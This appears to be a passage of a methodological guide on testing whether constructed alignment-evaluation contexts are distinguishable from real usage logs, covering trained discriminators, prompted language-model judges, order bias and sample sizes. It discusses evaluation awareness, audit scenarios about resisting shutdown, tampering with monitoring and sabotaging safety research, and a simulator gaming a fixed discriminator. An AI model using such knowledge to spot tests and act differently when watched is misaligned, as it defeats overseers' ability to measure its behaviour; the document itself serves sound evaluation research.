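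Unreliable raters would explain why people found so little difference between the collections, but three classifiers' accuracy on fresh conversations shows that the collections do differ in some way. It is still unclear whether the difference matters, and Veyret and colleagues say that finding out will take further error analysis. They did not report a real-versus-real control. An evaluator in this position should remove any suspicious cue from both samples and train again.

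The study also shows that evaluators should not judge realism from a plot. In a two-dimensional map of the encoder's embeddings, Qwen's conversations overlapped so much with the real ones that the researchers called the two sets indistinguishable. Yet a classifier built on the same encoder separated them almost perfectly. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can easily discard the ones that distinguish the sets.

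### Checking the classifier

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) noted in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* that a poor discriminator makes machine-written dialogue look human. They therefore tested their discriminators on cases in which a perfect one would be right either half of the time or always. These extreme cases reveal bugs and very weak classifiers. An evaluator can measure strength more finely by planting a difference of a chosen size.

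1. Divide a set of real logs at random into two halves, keeping each user and project in one half.
2. In one half, edit a known share of the contexts so that each contains something that no unedited log contains.
3. Train the discriminator to tell the halves apart, with the same settings and sample sizes as in the main test.
4. Compare its held-out accuracy with the best possible accuracy, which follows from the share of edited contexts.

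If the evaluator edits 20% of the contexts in one half, the total variation distance between the halves is 0.20 and the best possible accuracy is 0.60. A discriminator with an accuracy of 0.57 detects a distance of 0.14, or 70% of the planted difference. An accuracy of 0.51 on 1,000 held-out contexts could easily be due to chance, because the standard error is about 0.016.

The plants should resemble the faults the evaluator worries about. A strange word is easy to find, so detecting it shows little more than that the code works. An impossible tool result near the end of the session tests whether the discriminator uses text that far into the context. Swapping the project files of two sessions tests whether it can connect distant parts of the context. If it finds the tool result but misses the swapped files, a score of 0.52 in the main test does not rule out incoherent contexts. Both halves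 must pass through the same editing software, or the discriminator may detect a change in spacing or file format instead of the plant.

A learning curve shows whether more data would help. The evaluator trains the same classifier on, for example, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 contexts and measures each version on the same held-out contexts. If the accuracies are 0.56, 0.61 and 0.65, the curve is still rising, and 0.65 probably understates the difference. A curve that levels off at 0.65 suggests that more data would do little for this classifier, though a more flexible one might do better. If the curve stays at 0.5, there may be no difference to find, or the classifier may need more examples to find it. The evaluator can help to decide between these explanations by planting a difference of a similar kind and checking whether the classifier detects it.

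Trying several kinds of classifier also helps, because each may miss differences that others detect. Each accuracy is a lower limit on the best possible one, so the highest is the most informative. The evaluator should set aside part of the training data to choose the type of classifier, its settings and when to stop training, and should use the held-out contexts only once, to test the winner. Choosing the winner by its held-out accuracy would inflate its score. For example, if constructed and real contexts did not differ at all, and an evaluator tested ten classifiers with independent errors on 200 held-out contexts, the best would score about 0.55 on average by luck alone. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* followed a similar rule for its final scores, training each discriminator three times and keeping the version with the best accuracy on separate validation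 data.

A classifier can also succeed for the wrong reasons. *SimEval-IR* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating simulated users of search engines, requires two extra tests. In one, the classifier gets only metadata, and in the other, it is trained on shuffled labels. If either reaches an AUC of 0.55 or more, the toolkit withholds the realism score. Shuffled labels should never produce a good classifier, so that test catches errors in the code. For constructed contexts, the evaluator should delete any metadata that the tested model never receives and retrain the classifier. But if the model does receive timestamps, a wrong timestamp format is a flaw in the construction, and withholding the score would hide it.

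### When a discriminator goes out of date

A discriminator that was strong enough for one version of a simulator may be too weak for the next. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* gives the clearest evidence. It used reinforcement learning to train a simulated user, with rewards for communicating its task and for writing messages that a discriminator classified as real. When the discriminator was left unchanged, the simulator learned to earn nearly the full naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. It settled into a narrow range of lengths that reliably passed as real.

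For the final evaluation, the researchers trained a new discriminator for each simulator. These discriminators gave conversations from the starting model an average probability of 25.3% of being real, and those from the model trained against the fixed discriminator only 0.8%. Training to fool one classifier had made the simulator much easier for another to detect. This qualifies the argument in *AutoSim* that a simulator cannot pass a discriminator by matching a few numbers, because it can if the discriminator stays the same for long enough.

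For their main model, UserLM-2.0, the researchers retrained the discriminator every 25 steps, drawing half of its new training examples from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones. They applied every version of the discriminator to conversations from every stage of training. Older discriminators mostly rated later conversations as real, but retrained ones still recognised conversations from earlier stages as simulated. A realism score from an old discriminator would therefore have risen during training even if fresh discriminators could still recognise the simulator.

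Retraining did not make UserLM-2.0 hard to detect, and three discriminators gave very different impressions of it:

| Discriminator | Starting model | UserLM-2.0 | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the particular simulator | 25.3 | 9.4 | 96.4 |
| Trained on all simulators together | 50.7 | 36.1 | 84.3 |
| Pangram, a general detector of AI text | 50.7 | 59.2 | 85.1 |

The first two rows show the average probability, in percent, that a conversation is real. The third shows the share of text that Pangram classifies as human. Training made the simulator more realistic by Pangram's scores but less realistic by the other two measures.

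These averages also put lower limits on the total variation distance between UserLM-2.0 and real users. Pangram's scores imply a distance of at least 0.26, so the best possible classifier would have an accuracy of at least 0.63. The discriminator trained on all simulators raises that lower limit on accuracy to 0.74, and the specialised one raises it to roughly 0.93. The last figure is approximate because the score for real users is an average over all the specialised discriminators. Pangram had a further disadvantage because it usually read little more than the first 100 words of a conversation.

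The researchers count a conversation as natural if any one of the three discriminators gives it at least 50%, and 71.8% of UserLM-2.0's conversations pass. This rule may be reasonable for choosing usable conversations, but it would be a poor test of realism because adding a weak discriminator can raise the pass rate but not lower it.

Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by training a new discriminator for every version of their simulator. In each round, they find the simulated messages that did most to make a session look fake, generate eight alternatives to each, and train the simulator to prefer the most convincing one. After three rounds, the correlation between new discriminators' labels and the true ones at the tenth turn had fallen from 0.80 to 0.34, where 0 means guessing. Human annotators who knew the simulators well and saw the right answer after each pair picked out the real session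 67% of the time before the first round and 55% after the third. With 100 pairs per version, 55% is compatible with guessing.

Every discriminator was new, so the decline cannot come from an outdated one. The decline may still overstate the progress, because the remaining differences could be too subtle to learn from 1,600 sessions, and the researchers did not publish a learning curve. They also did not test old discriminators on new simulators, so their results don't show how quickly a discriminator goes out of date.

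A discriminator can fail on a new simulator even if nobody has trained that simulator to fool it. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) studied simulated customers of a shopping assistant. A discriminator trained on prompted simulators recognised only about 4% of the conversations from fine-tuned simulators, while one trained on fine-tuned simulators recognised about 98% of the conversations from prompted ones. Prompted simulators probably have obvious faults that a discriminator can rely on without learning any subtler ones.

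The same thing can happen when developers improve a pipeline by hand. If they change prompts and templates until the score falls, they are selecting contexts that one discriminator misclassifies. They can use that discriminator to guide the work, but should train another on the finished contexts before reporting a score. They should test the new discriminator on held-out logs that nobody used during development, and include some contexts from earlier pipeline versions in its training data so that it can still detect old faults if they return.

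## Using a language model as the discriminator

An evaluator with only a few dozen real logs cannot train a good discriminator on them, but can prompt a language model to act as the judge. The evaluator shows the model one transcript and asks whether it is real, or shows it a pair and asks which is real, then counts the answers. A prompted judge needs no labelled training examples, so the evaluator can use every context for scoring. It can also read sessions far too long for a trained encoder and give reasons for its answers, which the evaluator can use as a list of suspected faults in the constructed contexts.

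The judge has to rely on its existing associations with tests and real use, which may be wrong. It also reads too little at once to detect patterns across a sample, such as simulated customers saying goodbye more often than real ones. It may well catch an impossible tool result, which is odd in any transcript, but miss a habit that is odd only because of how often it appears.

The judge can also be the model under test. Its answers then show whether that model can recognise constructed contexts when asked. Ahlqvist and colleagues regard this ability as close to an upper limit on the model's evaluation awareness, and its unprompted remarks about being tested as a lower limit. The model might exceed the upper limit if the question were worded differently or the prompt included labelled examples.

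### Ratings and win rates

In a single-transcript rating, the judge reads one transcript and scores how real it seems. Kissane and colleagues used a scale from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated real transcripts this way, its scores clustered at both ends of the scale, and it sometimes confidently labelled the lead researcher's coding sessions as tests. A low rating for a constructed context therefore means little unless the evaluator knows how real transcripts score.

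Another judge erred in the opposite direction. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of synthetic business meetings made at the transcription company Otter.ai. GPT-5.4 was given 50 real and 50 synthetic transcripts, one full transcript at a time. It labeled every real meeting correctly but only 9 of the synthetic ones, for an accuracy of 59%. The transcripts it called synthetic therefore split 9 to 0, and chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 300 trials. The judge had detected a difference, but its threshold for calling a transcript synthetic was too high for the accuracy to show much of it. An evaluator can avoid this problem by asking the judge for graded scores and comparing the scores of real and synthetic transcripts.

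The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which a judge ranks the constructed transcript as more realistic than the real one, so it needs no cutoff. The evaluator tells the judge that exactly one transcript in each pair is real, so even a judge that tends to call everything real, or everything a test, has to choose between them.

At parity, constructed transcripts win 50% of the time. If constructed and real transcripts came from the same distribution, and the evaluator randomised their order, every judge would perform at chance in the long run. A 50% win rate does not prove that the distributions match, because a judge that guesses also produces it. A rate well above 50% is also evidence of a difference. If constructed transcripts win 66% of the time, reversing the judge's answers would identify the real transcript in about 66% of pairs.

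A win rate is not on the same scale as the accuracy of a C2ST. With random order, the judge's accuracy on pairs is 1 − w, where w is the win rate, and it obeys the same upper limit as the AUC of a classifier. For win rates below one half, rearranging that limit gives

TV ≥ 1 − √(2w).

A win rate of 4.6% implies a total variation distance of at least 0.70. At a win rate of 32.8%, the minimum distance falls to 0.19. At that minimum, the best possible classifier would label about 60% of single transcripts correctly, even though the judge is right about 67% of pairs.

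Kissane and colleagues also tried showing the judge one constructed transcript among many real ones. Long coding sessions soon filled the context window, and the judge began picking whichever transcript stood out from the rest, for instance a constructed chat that was much longer than the WildChat conversations around it. The researchers considered this cheating because they wanted to know what the judge would classify as a test. Any reliable difference counts in a C2ST, but this difference in length came from a narrow choice of real transcripts and would have misled a trained classifier too.

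### Real materials in coding audits

In the experiment where Kissane and colleagues gave an auditor model real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, they used five debugging tasks. In each task, the auditor asked the tested model to make a failing test pass without changing the tests, although no correct code could pass. The researchers ran ten audits per task and paired each of the 50 transcripts with 25 real Claude Code sessions.

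The average win rate rose a lot, from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the real sessions were few and all came from one researcher, so the judge may have compared the audits with one person's projects and habits. Sonnet 4.5 also served as auditor, tested model and judge. In further tests, the materials helped both a weaker and a stronger auditor, and codebases less relevant to the task gave only slightly lower win rates. The materials also consistently improved realism on routine programming tasks with nothing suspicious about them.

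For a second comparison, the researchers had Sonnet 4.5 compare 30 real transcripts with one another: 10 coding sessions, 10 WildChat conversations with harmful requests or misuse, and 10 with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. Every pair has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate must be 50% and only the differences between groups are informative. The coding sessions won most often and the harmful conversations least often, so the judge tended to mistake real harmful conversations for tests. This bias was weaker when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge.

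A context built around a harmful request will therefore tend to get a low win rate against ordinary logs, however good the construction. Adding real harmful transcripts to the comparison reduces this bias, and their win rate is a better target than 50%. If real harmful chats win 25% of their pairs against ordinary logs, constructed harmful chats that also win 25% match them on this test.

### Unrealistic environments and implausible tasks

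*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why a model may recognise a test. The first is the environment, such as a simulated user who writes oddly or a tool that returns implausible results, and the second is the task itself, such as an unusual chance to sabotage a research project. Environments can usually be improved without changing what the test measures. But Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) notes that many tests depend on suspicious features of the task, such as unusual authority or access to sensitive information, because these provoke the behaviour under study. Petri includes a prompted model that checks the auditor's messages and requests rewrites of unrealistic ones. This model is hard to calibrate because it has to remove faults in the environment while leaving the task intact, and the boundary between them is not always clear.

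An evaluator can measure the environment alone by keeping the task fixed. Souly and colleagues started with logs of Claude Code sessions at the UK AI Security Institute. A model summarised the task in each session, and an auditor ran the same tasks in software that imitated Claude Code's system prompt and tools. Other models then acted as judges, comparing the re-created sessions with the real ones in random order and with eight versions of the question. Most judges identified the re-creation less than half the time, and the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, did so 62% of the time.

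When the same software ran scenarios with opportunities to sabotage safety research, every judge distinguished them from real use more accurately. The judges' reasoning often cited the high stakes. The environment was already fairly convincing to the judges, so most of the remaining suspicion probably came from the task.

Environments that convince one generation of models may not convince the next. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 judged the re-created coding tasks of Ahlqvist and colleagues more realistic than the original sessions in less than 20% of pairs. These audits used different software and sessions, so the judges' greater ability may explain only part of the difference.

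Kissane and colleagues found that improving the environment hardly helped in a scenario where a coding agent learns that it is about to be shut down and can prevent it. Even with real prompts, tools and code, the win rate against the mixed set of real transcripts stayed near zero. A more detailed and plausible version of the scenario, without those materials, raised it to 15.0%, and adding them brought it to 19.3%. In a case like this, an evaluator should make the scenario more detailed and plausible before improving the tools.

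A task can make a model suspicious without making the test less valid. Souly and colleagues argue that if the same tasks occur equally often in deployment, the model will have the same suspicions there, so the test still represents deployment. This argument fails for tasks that never occur in deployment, which are often the ones evaluators most want to construct.

### The effect of order

The order of the transcripts can greatly change the result. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Menon tested this with ten constructed coding sessions, five about resisting shutdown and five about tampering with monitoring. Two judges compared each session with ten technical conversations from WildChat, three times in each order.

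Both judges found a constructed session more realistic when it came second. Moving it from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, depending on the scenario, and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. Sonnet wrote that one session "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, and that it "reflects a genuine research implementation" when it came second. Sonnet showed a similar order effect on audits made with the method of Kissane and colleagues.

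The same judges also rated each transcript on its own three times, from 0 to 10. No constructed session had a higher average rating than any real conversation, so the ratings predict a 0% win rate for constructed sessions in pairwise comparisons. But when the judges compared pairs, constructed sessions won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet and 4.4% to 7% with Opus, even after averaging over both orders.

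Order bias explains some of this disagreement. If a judge chose the second transcript in some pairs regardless of content and correctly identified the real one in all the others, constructed sessions would win only when they came second. Their average win rate would then be half the gap between their win rates in the two positions. For Sonnet, that would be about 15% to 22%, well below the observed rates, so Sonnet must have made other errors in pairs. For Opus, it would be 3.5% to 4.5%, which accounts for most of the constructed sessions' wins.

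The calculation also shows that balancing the order stops either class from benefiting from its position, but the pairs that the judge decides by position still pull the win rate towards 50%. A judge that always chose the second transcript would produce a win rate of exactly 50%, whatever the transcripts contained. The evaluator should therefore also report how often the judge chooses a different transcript when the order is reversed.

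Menon leaves open whether ratings or pairs better reflect the evaluation awareness that matters. The ratings are more informative here about whether the two collections differ. If the five constructed and ten real transcripts came from the same distribution, the constructed ones would take the five lowest places by chance only once in 3,003 trials. The same judge's 45% win rate therefore shows a weakness in the paired test and is not good evidence of realism. The reason for the difference is less certain, because the constructed transcripts were agent sessions with tool calls and the real ones were chatbot conversations. The judges may have been responding to the type of product.

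### The choice of judge

The judge's ability can affect the result more than the quality of the transcripts does. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested three models with the same auditor and scenarios, then had each model judge audits of itself. The constructed transcripts won 66% of pairs with Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, 12% with Sonnet 4.6, and 3% with Opus 4.7.

The tested model's own messages also differed between these audits, but they probably explain little of the gap. Kissane and colleagues had two judges assess audits of two models, and found that the choice of judge had a large effect on the win rate while the choice of tested model had little. They tried this with only one scenario.

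The right judge depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Haiku's 66% is encouraging if the question is whether Haiku would recognise these audits as tests, because its judgments tended to be wrong. To find out whether the audits differ from real use, the evaluator should use the strongest judges available, so the 3% from Opus is more informative.

Ahlqvist and colleagues say that nobody has validated their realism judgements against human labels. They did validate judges on a related task, which was to score how openly the tested model says that it is being tested, using 65 transcripts that a researcher had also scored. Claude Opus 5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the human scores when it scored only this property, and 0.76 when it scored about forty properties in one call. GPT-5.4, which had called nearly every meeting in the *OSynth* test real, reached only 0.25 even with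 the single question. Realism is a different property, but these results favour using recent judges and asking one question at a time.

The researchers also found cases in which a judge's preferences were intransitive, meaning that it may prefer transcript A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such preferences do not fit on a single scale of realism, so two pipelines could swap ranks if the evaluator compares them against a different set of real transcripts.

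A judge may be too lenient towards text from its own model family. Porada and colleagues revised their synthetic meetings until a judge accepted them as real. In early runs, the same Claude model did both the rewriting and the judging, and it usually accepted a meeting in the first round, even when the meeting had obvious faults such as tidy recaps and no abandoned topics. A Gemini judge kept finding such faults and accepted meetings only after several revisions. Critique refinement, a method from Ahlqvist and colleagues, carries the same risk because the tested model helps choose the auditor's messages and later judges the finished transcript.

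Another risk with public transcripts is that the judge may have been trained on them. Porada and colleagues raise this possibility for popular meeting collections and current models. A judge could then identify real meetings because it had memorised them, which would make the synthetic ones look less realistic than they are. WildChat has the same weakness because it has been public for years.

### Continuations of real sessions

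Evaluators can also keep the start of a real session and continue it, instead of inventing the whole session. Lim and Neo call this a continuation audit. They continued each of ten sessions in three scenarios with three tested models, giving 90 audits. The judge compared every transcript with the same 30 real sessions, ten of which contained misbehaviour so that misbehaviour alone would not reveal an audit. As the first section described, the win rates were 0.42 for continuations, 0.43 for their untouched source sessions and 0.29 for audits that an auditor invented from scratch.

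The source sessions are real, so their 0.43 is a real-versus-real control, and the continuations should be compared with it instead of 0.50. The average difference was −0.012 (95% confidence interval −0.040 to 0.015). Lim and Neo conclude that the judge could not reliably distinguish a continuation from its source.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because each continuation shares its prefix with its source. The ten sessions came from a larger pool with a median of 8 turns, where a turn includes all the agent's work on one user message, and the auditor added at most three exchanges. Most of what the judge read was therefore probably real text. The source session accounted for 92% of the variation in the audits' win rates, while the tested model and scenario together accounted for less than 1%. Lim and Neo take this to mean that a continuation gets its realism from its prefix. But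 the result would look the same if the judge had based its decision mostly on the prefix.

The data cannot rule out that the new turns in a continuation are as unrealistic as anything the auditor writes from scratch, because the real prefix could mask the difference. Audits invented from scratch scored 14 percentage points below real sessions. As a rough estimate, suppose the loss is proportional to the share of invented turns, and that invented turns in a continuation are no better than those in the other audits. The win rate should then fall by about 5 points if three of eight turns are invented, which is slightly outside the confidence interval, and by about 3 points if two of nine are, which is inside it.

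The judge may also have been lenient because the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrote the auditor's messages. It could still detect the auditor's work to some degree, since the fully invented audits had a clearly lower win rate.

The tested model's next action may depend mostly on the invented event in the last few turns, such as a rejected credential. The evaluator should therefore score both the whole transcript and the continuation on its own.

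The best comparison uses the rest of the source session as the real continuation. The judge reads the real prefix once, followed by the real continuation and the auditor's, and says which is real. OpenAI tested its simulated tools in a similar way. The real continuation contains messages from Claude, while the auditor's contains messages from another model, so the judge might tell them apart only by recognising the author. To prevent this, the evaluator can have the same model write the assistant's turns in both, or show the judge only the new user messages and tool results. Leaving out the prefix is simpler, but then the judge cannot check whether the continuations fit what came before.

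The evaluator can also check whether the judge uses the ending, for example by attaching each continuation to the wrong session, so that the user suddenly discusses another project. If the win rate for whole transcripts hardly falls, a score near the real-versus-real control is no evidence that the auditor's turns are realistic.

### How people compare

Porada and colleagues also ran a paired test with people. Raters from the meeting-transcription industry read one real and one synthetic excerpt of 150 to 300 words and tried to pick the synthetic one. They were right in 213 of 378 trials (56.3%), a win rate of 43.7%. When the synthetic excerpt came from a simpler pipeline without the rounds of revision, they were right in 43 of 54 trials (79.6%). This control shows that the raters were paying attention and could detect obvious faults.

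The 56.3% figure is close to 50% partly because the excerpts were short. The meetings average about 2,900 words, or roughly 13 excerpts. If every excerpt carried the same amount of independent evidence, a reader who could combine all of it would be right about 72% of the time. Excerpts from one meeting will share many faults, so the true figure is probably lower. When raters correctly identified a synthetic excerpt, they often mentioned overly explicit agendas, little overlapping speech and unusually clean changes of topic. The clean topic changes should be easier to notice in a longer excerpt.

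### A protocol for a prompted judge

1. Choose real transcripts from the same product as the constructed ones and, where possible, with similar tasks and a similar degree of harm. Set aside any that helped to develop the contexts or the judge's prompt.
2. Cut both transcripts in each pair to the same length, and check that the cut keeps the part under test. Menon, for example, had to confirm that shortening the long sessions had not removed the shutdown alert.
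3. Show every pair in both orders. Report the win rate for each position and how often the judge changes its answer.
4. Include pairs of real transcripts, with the same prompt, and report the win rate of each kind of real transcript.
5. Use several judges, including the tested model and a strong model from another family. At least one should have had no part in building the contexts.
6. Ask only about realism, in several wordings. A question about which transcript is a test may encourage the judge to treat harm as a clue, so also try asking which one is synthetic.
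7. Plant an obvious fault in some real transcripts to confirm that the judge can detect it, especially late in a long session.
8. If the contexts contain real text, score the constructed part separately.

Suppose the tested model is the judge, and constructed debugging sessions win 44% of pairs when they come second and 30% when they come first, an average of 37%. Real debugging sessions win 46% against the same reference transcripts. With a stronger judge from another model family, constructed sessions win 12% and real ones win 47%. The tested model would probably not recognise many of these sessions as constructed, but the stronger judge's results show a large difference that the next version of the tested model might also detect. The evaluator should read the stronger judge's explanations, fix the faults they identify, and repeat the test with real transcripts that were not used to make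 the fixes.

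## How many contexts the test needs

With few contexts, held-out accuracy can be far from the discriminator's true accuracy by chance. An evaluator should therefore work out the required sample size before collecting any contexts. That size depends on whether the aim is to detect a difference or to show that any difference is small.

### Thresholds and power

If constructed contexts and logs do not differ, the accuracy on n held-out contexts is roughly normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore rejects the null hypothesis when the accuracy exceeds

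0.5 + 1.645 / (2√n),

where 1.645 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. The threshold is about 0.65 for 30 held-out contexts, 0.58 for 100 and 0.526 for 1,000.

With very small samples, it is better to use exact binomial probabilities. Guessing gets at least 14 of 20 labels right 5.8% of the time, slightly above the 5% limit, so the test has to require 15. Guessing reaches 15 only 2.1% of the time, so the test is stricter than the evaluator intended and misses more real differences.

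The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. If the discriminator's true accuracy is ½ + ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that the power is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(¼ − ε²) ),

where α is the significance level and Φ is the normal distribution function. Setting α to 0.05 and the power to 80%, and solving for n, gives the third column of this table.

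| True accuracy | Minimum total variation distance | Held-out contexts for 80% power | Power with 200 held-out contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.02 | about 15,500 | 9% |
| 0.52 | 0.04 | about 3,900 | 14% |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | about 620 | 41% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | about 150 | 89% |
| 0.65 | 0.30 | about 67 | over 99% |

Halving the margin over chance roughly quadruples the number of contexts needed. The counts include both classes but not the training data. They also depend on the accuracy of the classifier the evaluator trains, so a weaker classifier needs more contexts to detect the same difference.

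### Showing that a difference is small

Suppose a discriminator scores 0.52 on 200 held-out contexts. This is below the threshold of 0.558, but it does not show that the constructed contexts are indistinguishable from real ones. The test had only a 41% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 0.55. The 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 0.45 to 0.59, and an accuracy of 0.59 would mean a total variation distance of at least 0.18.

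Even this interval concerns only one trained classifier, and a stronger one might score 0.70 on the same contexts.

To claim that a difference is small, the evaluator needs an equivalence margin, the largest accuracy that still counts as acceptable. Medical statisticians use the same idea to show that a cheaper treatment is not meaningfully worse than an established one. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) apply it to classifiers in *Beyond Point Estimates* and advise basing the margin on what matters in the application. The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the result. Otherwise, an evaluator who got an upper confidence limit of 0.57 could set the margin at 0.58 to fit the result.

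With a margin of 0.55, the null hypothesis is that the true accuracy is at least 0.55. The evaluator rejects it if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is below 0.55. With 1,000 held-out contexts, the observed accuracy has to be below about 0.524. With 200, it has to be below 0.492, so even an observed accuracy of exactly 0.5, which is chance, would not establish equivalence.

If the true accuracy is 0.50, the evaluator needs about 620 held-out contexts for an 80% chance of success. The number rises to about 1,700 if the true accuracy is 0.52 and about 15,000 if it is 0.54, because the accuracy is then closer to the margin. An evaluator who expects a small difference should plan for the larger numbers.

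A successful test supports only the claim that this discriminator, with its training data and the features it could read, would label fewer than 55% of fresh contexts correctly. This means it detects a total variation distance of less than 0.10. If the discriminator recovered only 70% of a planted difference, a detected distance of 0.10 would correspond to an actual distance of about 0.14, but only for differences like the planted one.

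The evaluator can also set the margin relative to the real-versus-real control, for example by requiring the accuracy on constructed contexts to exceed the control's by less than 0.05. This takes more data because both accuracies are uncertain. If the true accuracies are equal and the tests use separate samples, each test needs about 1,200 held-out contexts for 80% power.

### Dividing the data

Contexts used to train the classifier can't be used to score it. Machine-learning practitioners often train on 80% of their data because they want the best classifier, but that split can be a poor choice for a two-sample test. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 contexts, and the classifier reaches a true accuracy of 0.56 when trained on 500 and 0.58 when trained on 800. Training on 500 leaves 500 for scoring and gives the test a power of 85%. Training on 800 leaves only 200 for scoring, which lowers the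 power to 73% even though the classifier is more accurate.

Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2020), in *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two-sample testing*, proved that splitting the data evenly between training and testing maximises power for one family of linear classifiers on normally distributed data. They also ran simulations with 200 points per sample and 200 dimensions. In one setting, the power was 72% when they trained on half of the data, 50% when they trained on 80%, and 30% when they trained on 90%. It was 44% when they trained on 10%.

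Text classifiers may behave differently. A fine-tuned language model might perform at chance until it is trained on a thousand examples, then improve quickly. An even split of a small sample would then be useless. A learning curve from a pilot sample shows whether this happens. Without one, an even split is a reasonable default.

With cross-validation, the analyst doesn't have to choose which contexts to hold out from training. In five-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into five parts and trains five classifiers, each on four of the parts. Each classifier is then scored on the remaining part, so every context gets one held-out prediction. But the five training sets overlap, so the errors are correlated and the binomial threshold no longer applies.

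A permutation test simulates the null hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the contexts. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the labels, reruns the entire cross-validation, and records the accuracy. If b of B shuffles give an accuracy at least as high as the original one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005.

Kim, Ramdas and colleagues describe two permutation tests for a single split into training and held-out data. In the full test, the analyst shuffles all the labels and retrains the classifier after each shuffle. In the half-permutation test, the analyst trains the classifier once and shuffles only the held-out labels. Both tests keep the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any sample size. The researchers expect the full test to be somewhat more powerful, but 199 rounds of fine-tuning a large language model would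 be very expensive, and the half-permutation test needs only one.

Permutation p-values are a poor measure of the size of a difference. In the synthetic driving data of Lu and colleagues, accuracies of 0.531 and 0.649 both have a p-value of 0.012, probably because that was the smallest value their number of shuffles allowed. An evaluator who reported only the p-values would hide how much larger the second difference is.

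### Contexts that are not independent

All these sample sizes assume that the held-out contexts are independent of one another. But even after a grouped split, a user's held-out sessions resemble one another. If the discriminator correctly classifies one session from a user with unusual habits, it will probably classify the next one correctly too.

Let ρ be the correlation between the discriminator's successes on two contexts from the same user. If every user contributes m contexts, then n contexts contain about as much information as

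n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,000 contexts from 20 users, m is 50. With ρ = 0.2, the denominator is 10.8 and the effective sample size is about 93. The threshold for significance rises from 0.526 to about 0.585. An accuracy of 0.55 would look like overwhelming evidence of a difference to an evaluator who ignored the grouping, but chance would produce it about one time in six.

Adding sessions from the same users hardly helps. As the number of sessions per user (m) grows, the effective size approaches the number of users divided by ρ, so at ρ = 0.2, 20 users can never be worth more than 100 independent contexts. Drawing 1,000 contexts from 200 users, five from each, gives an effective size of about 556. Ahlqvist and colleagues used roughly 3,000 donated Claude Code sessions from four people, which would be worth about 20 independent contexts at the same correlation.

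The same correction applies to constructed contexts that share a scenario, a template or a source session. If ρ were again 0.2, 500 contexts built from 12 scenarios would give about as much information as 55 independent ones. An evaluator with thousands of independent logs and 12 scenarios still has a small sample, because the accuracy on constructed contexts remains uncertain.

Hong and colleagues simulated how often 95% confidence intervals for accuracy contain the true value when they ignore grouping in the data. The simulations used a three-class problem with 50 to 200 groups of 100 to 300 observations each, and strong correlation within groups. When all observations in a group were equally correlated, the intervals contained the true accuracy only 28% to 45% of the time. When the correlation weakened with distance, as it might between sessions months apart, they contained it 85% to 92%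 of the time.

To correct for this, they add up the errors within each group and estimate the uncertainty from how much these totals vary between groups. The resulting intervals contained the true accuracy 93% to 95% of the time under either kind of correlation. This method doesn't require an estimate of ρ and allows groups of different sizes, but it needs many groups. With a few dozen users or fewer, the intervals can be somewhat too narrow.

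The evaluator can estimate ρ from a pilot sample and multiply the required number of contexts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five contexts per user (m = 5) and ρ = 0.2, detecting an accuracy of 0.55 takes about 1,100 held-out contexts instead of 620. In a permutation test, the evaluator should shuffle the labels of whole groups, because shuffling individual sessions would break up the correlation and make chance results look rarer than they are. If each constructed context continues a particular real session, the evaluator should swap labels within each pair.

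### The dispute over accuracy

Statisticians disagree about whether accuracy is a good test statistic. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2017), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, argue that it wastes data. They simulated samples of 40 points with 23 features, in which the two classes differed only in their averages. Tests that compared the averages directly, such as variants of Hotelling's test, usually detected the difference more often than tests based on accuracy. In brain scans of about 200 people who listened to voices and other sounds, a test of averages identified 1,232 brain regions that responded differently to the two, compared with 441 for an accuracy test.

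They give several reasons why accuracy tests were less powerful than tests of averages. Accuracy can take only a few values in a small sample, and a held-out test uses only part of the data for scoring. The simulated differences also suited the tests of averages. Replacing cross-validation with a bootstrap made the accuracy tests more powerful, but still less powerful than the tests of averages. In this bootstrap, the analyst repeatedly draws training sets with replacement and scores the points left out. With 50 bootstrap samples and 300 permutations, this takes about 15,000 training runs, which is practical for a classifier that uses word counts but not for a fine-tuned language model.

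Two theoretical papers are more favourable to accuracy. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues show that an accuracy test will detect a difference, given enough samples, if the classifier's true accuracy stays above chance by any fixed amount. For normal distributions with different averages, they show that the test's power depends on the sample size, the number of features and the size of the difference in the same way as the power of Hotelling's test does. Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023), in *Minimax optimal testing by classification*, prove that accuracy tests need nearly the smallest possible number of samples in the worst case, up to constant factors, for several broad classes of distributions. They had expected that reducing each prediction to a yes or no would lose too much power for this.

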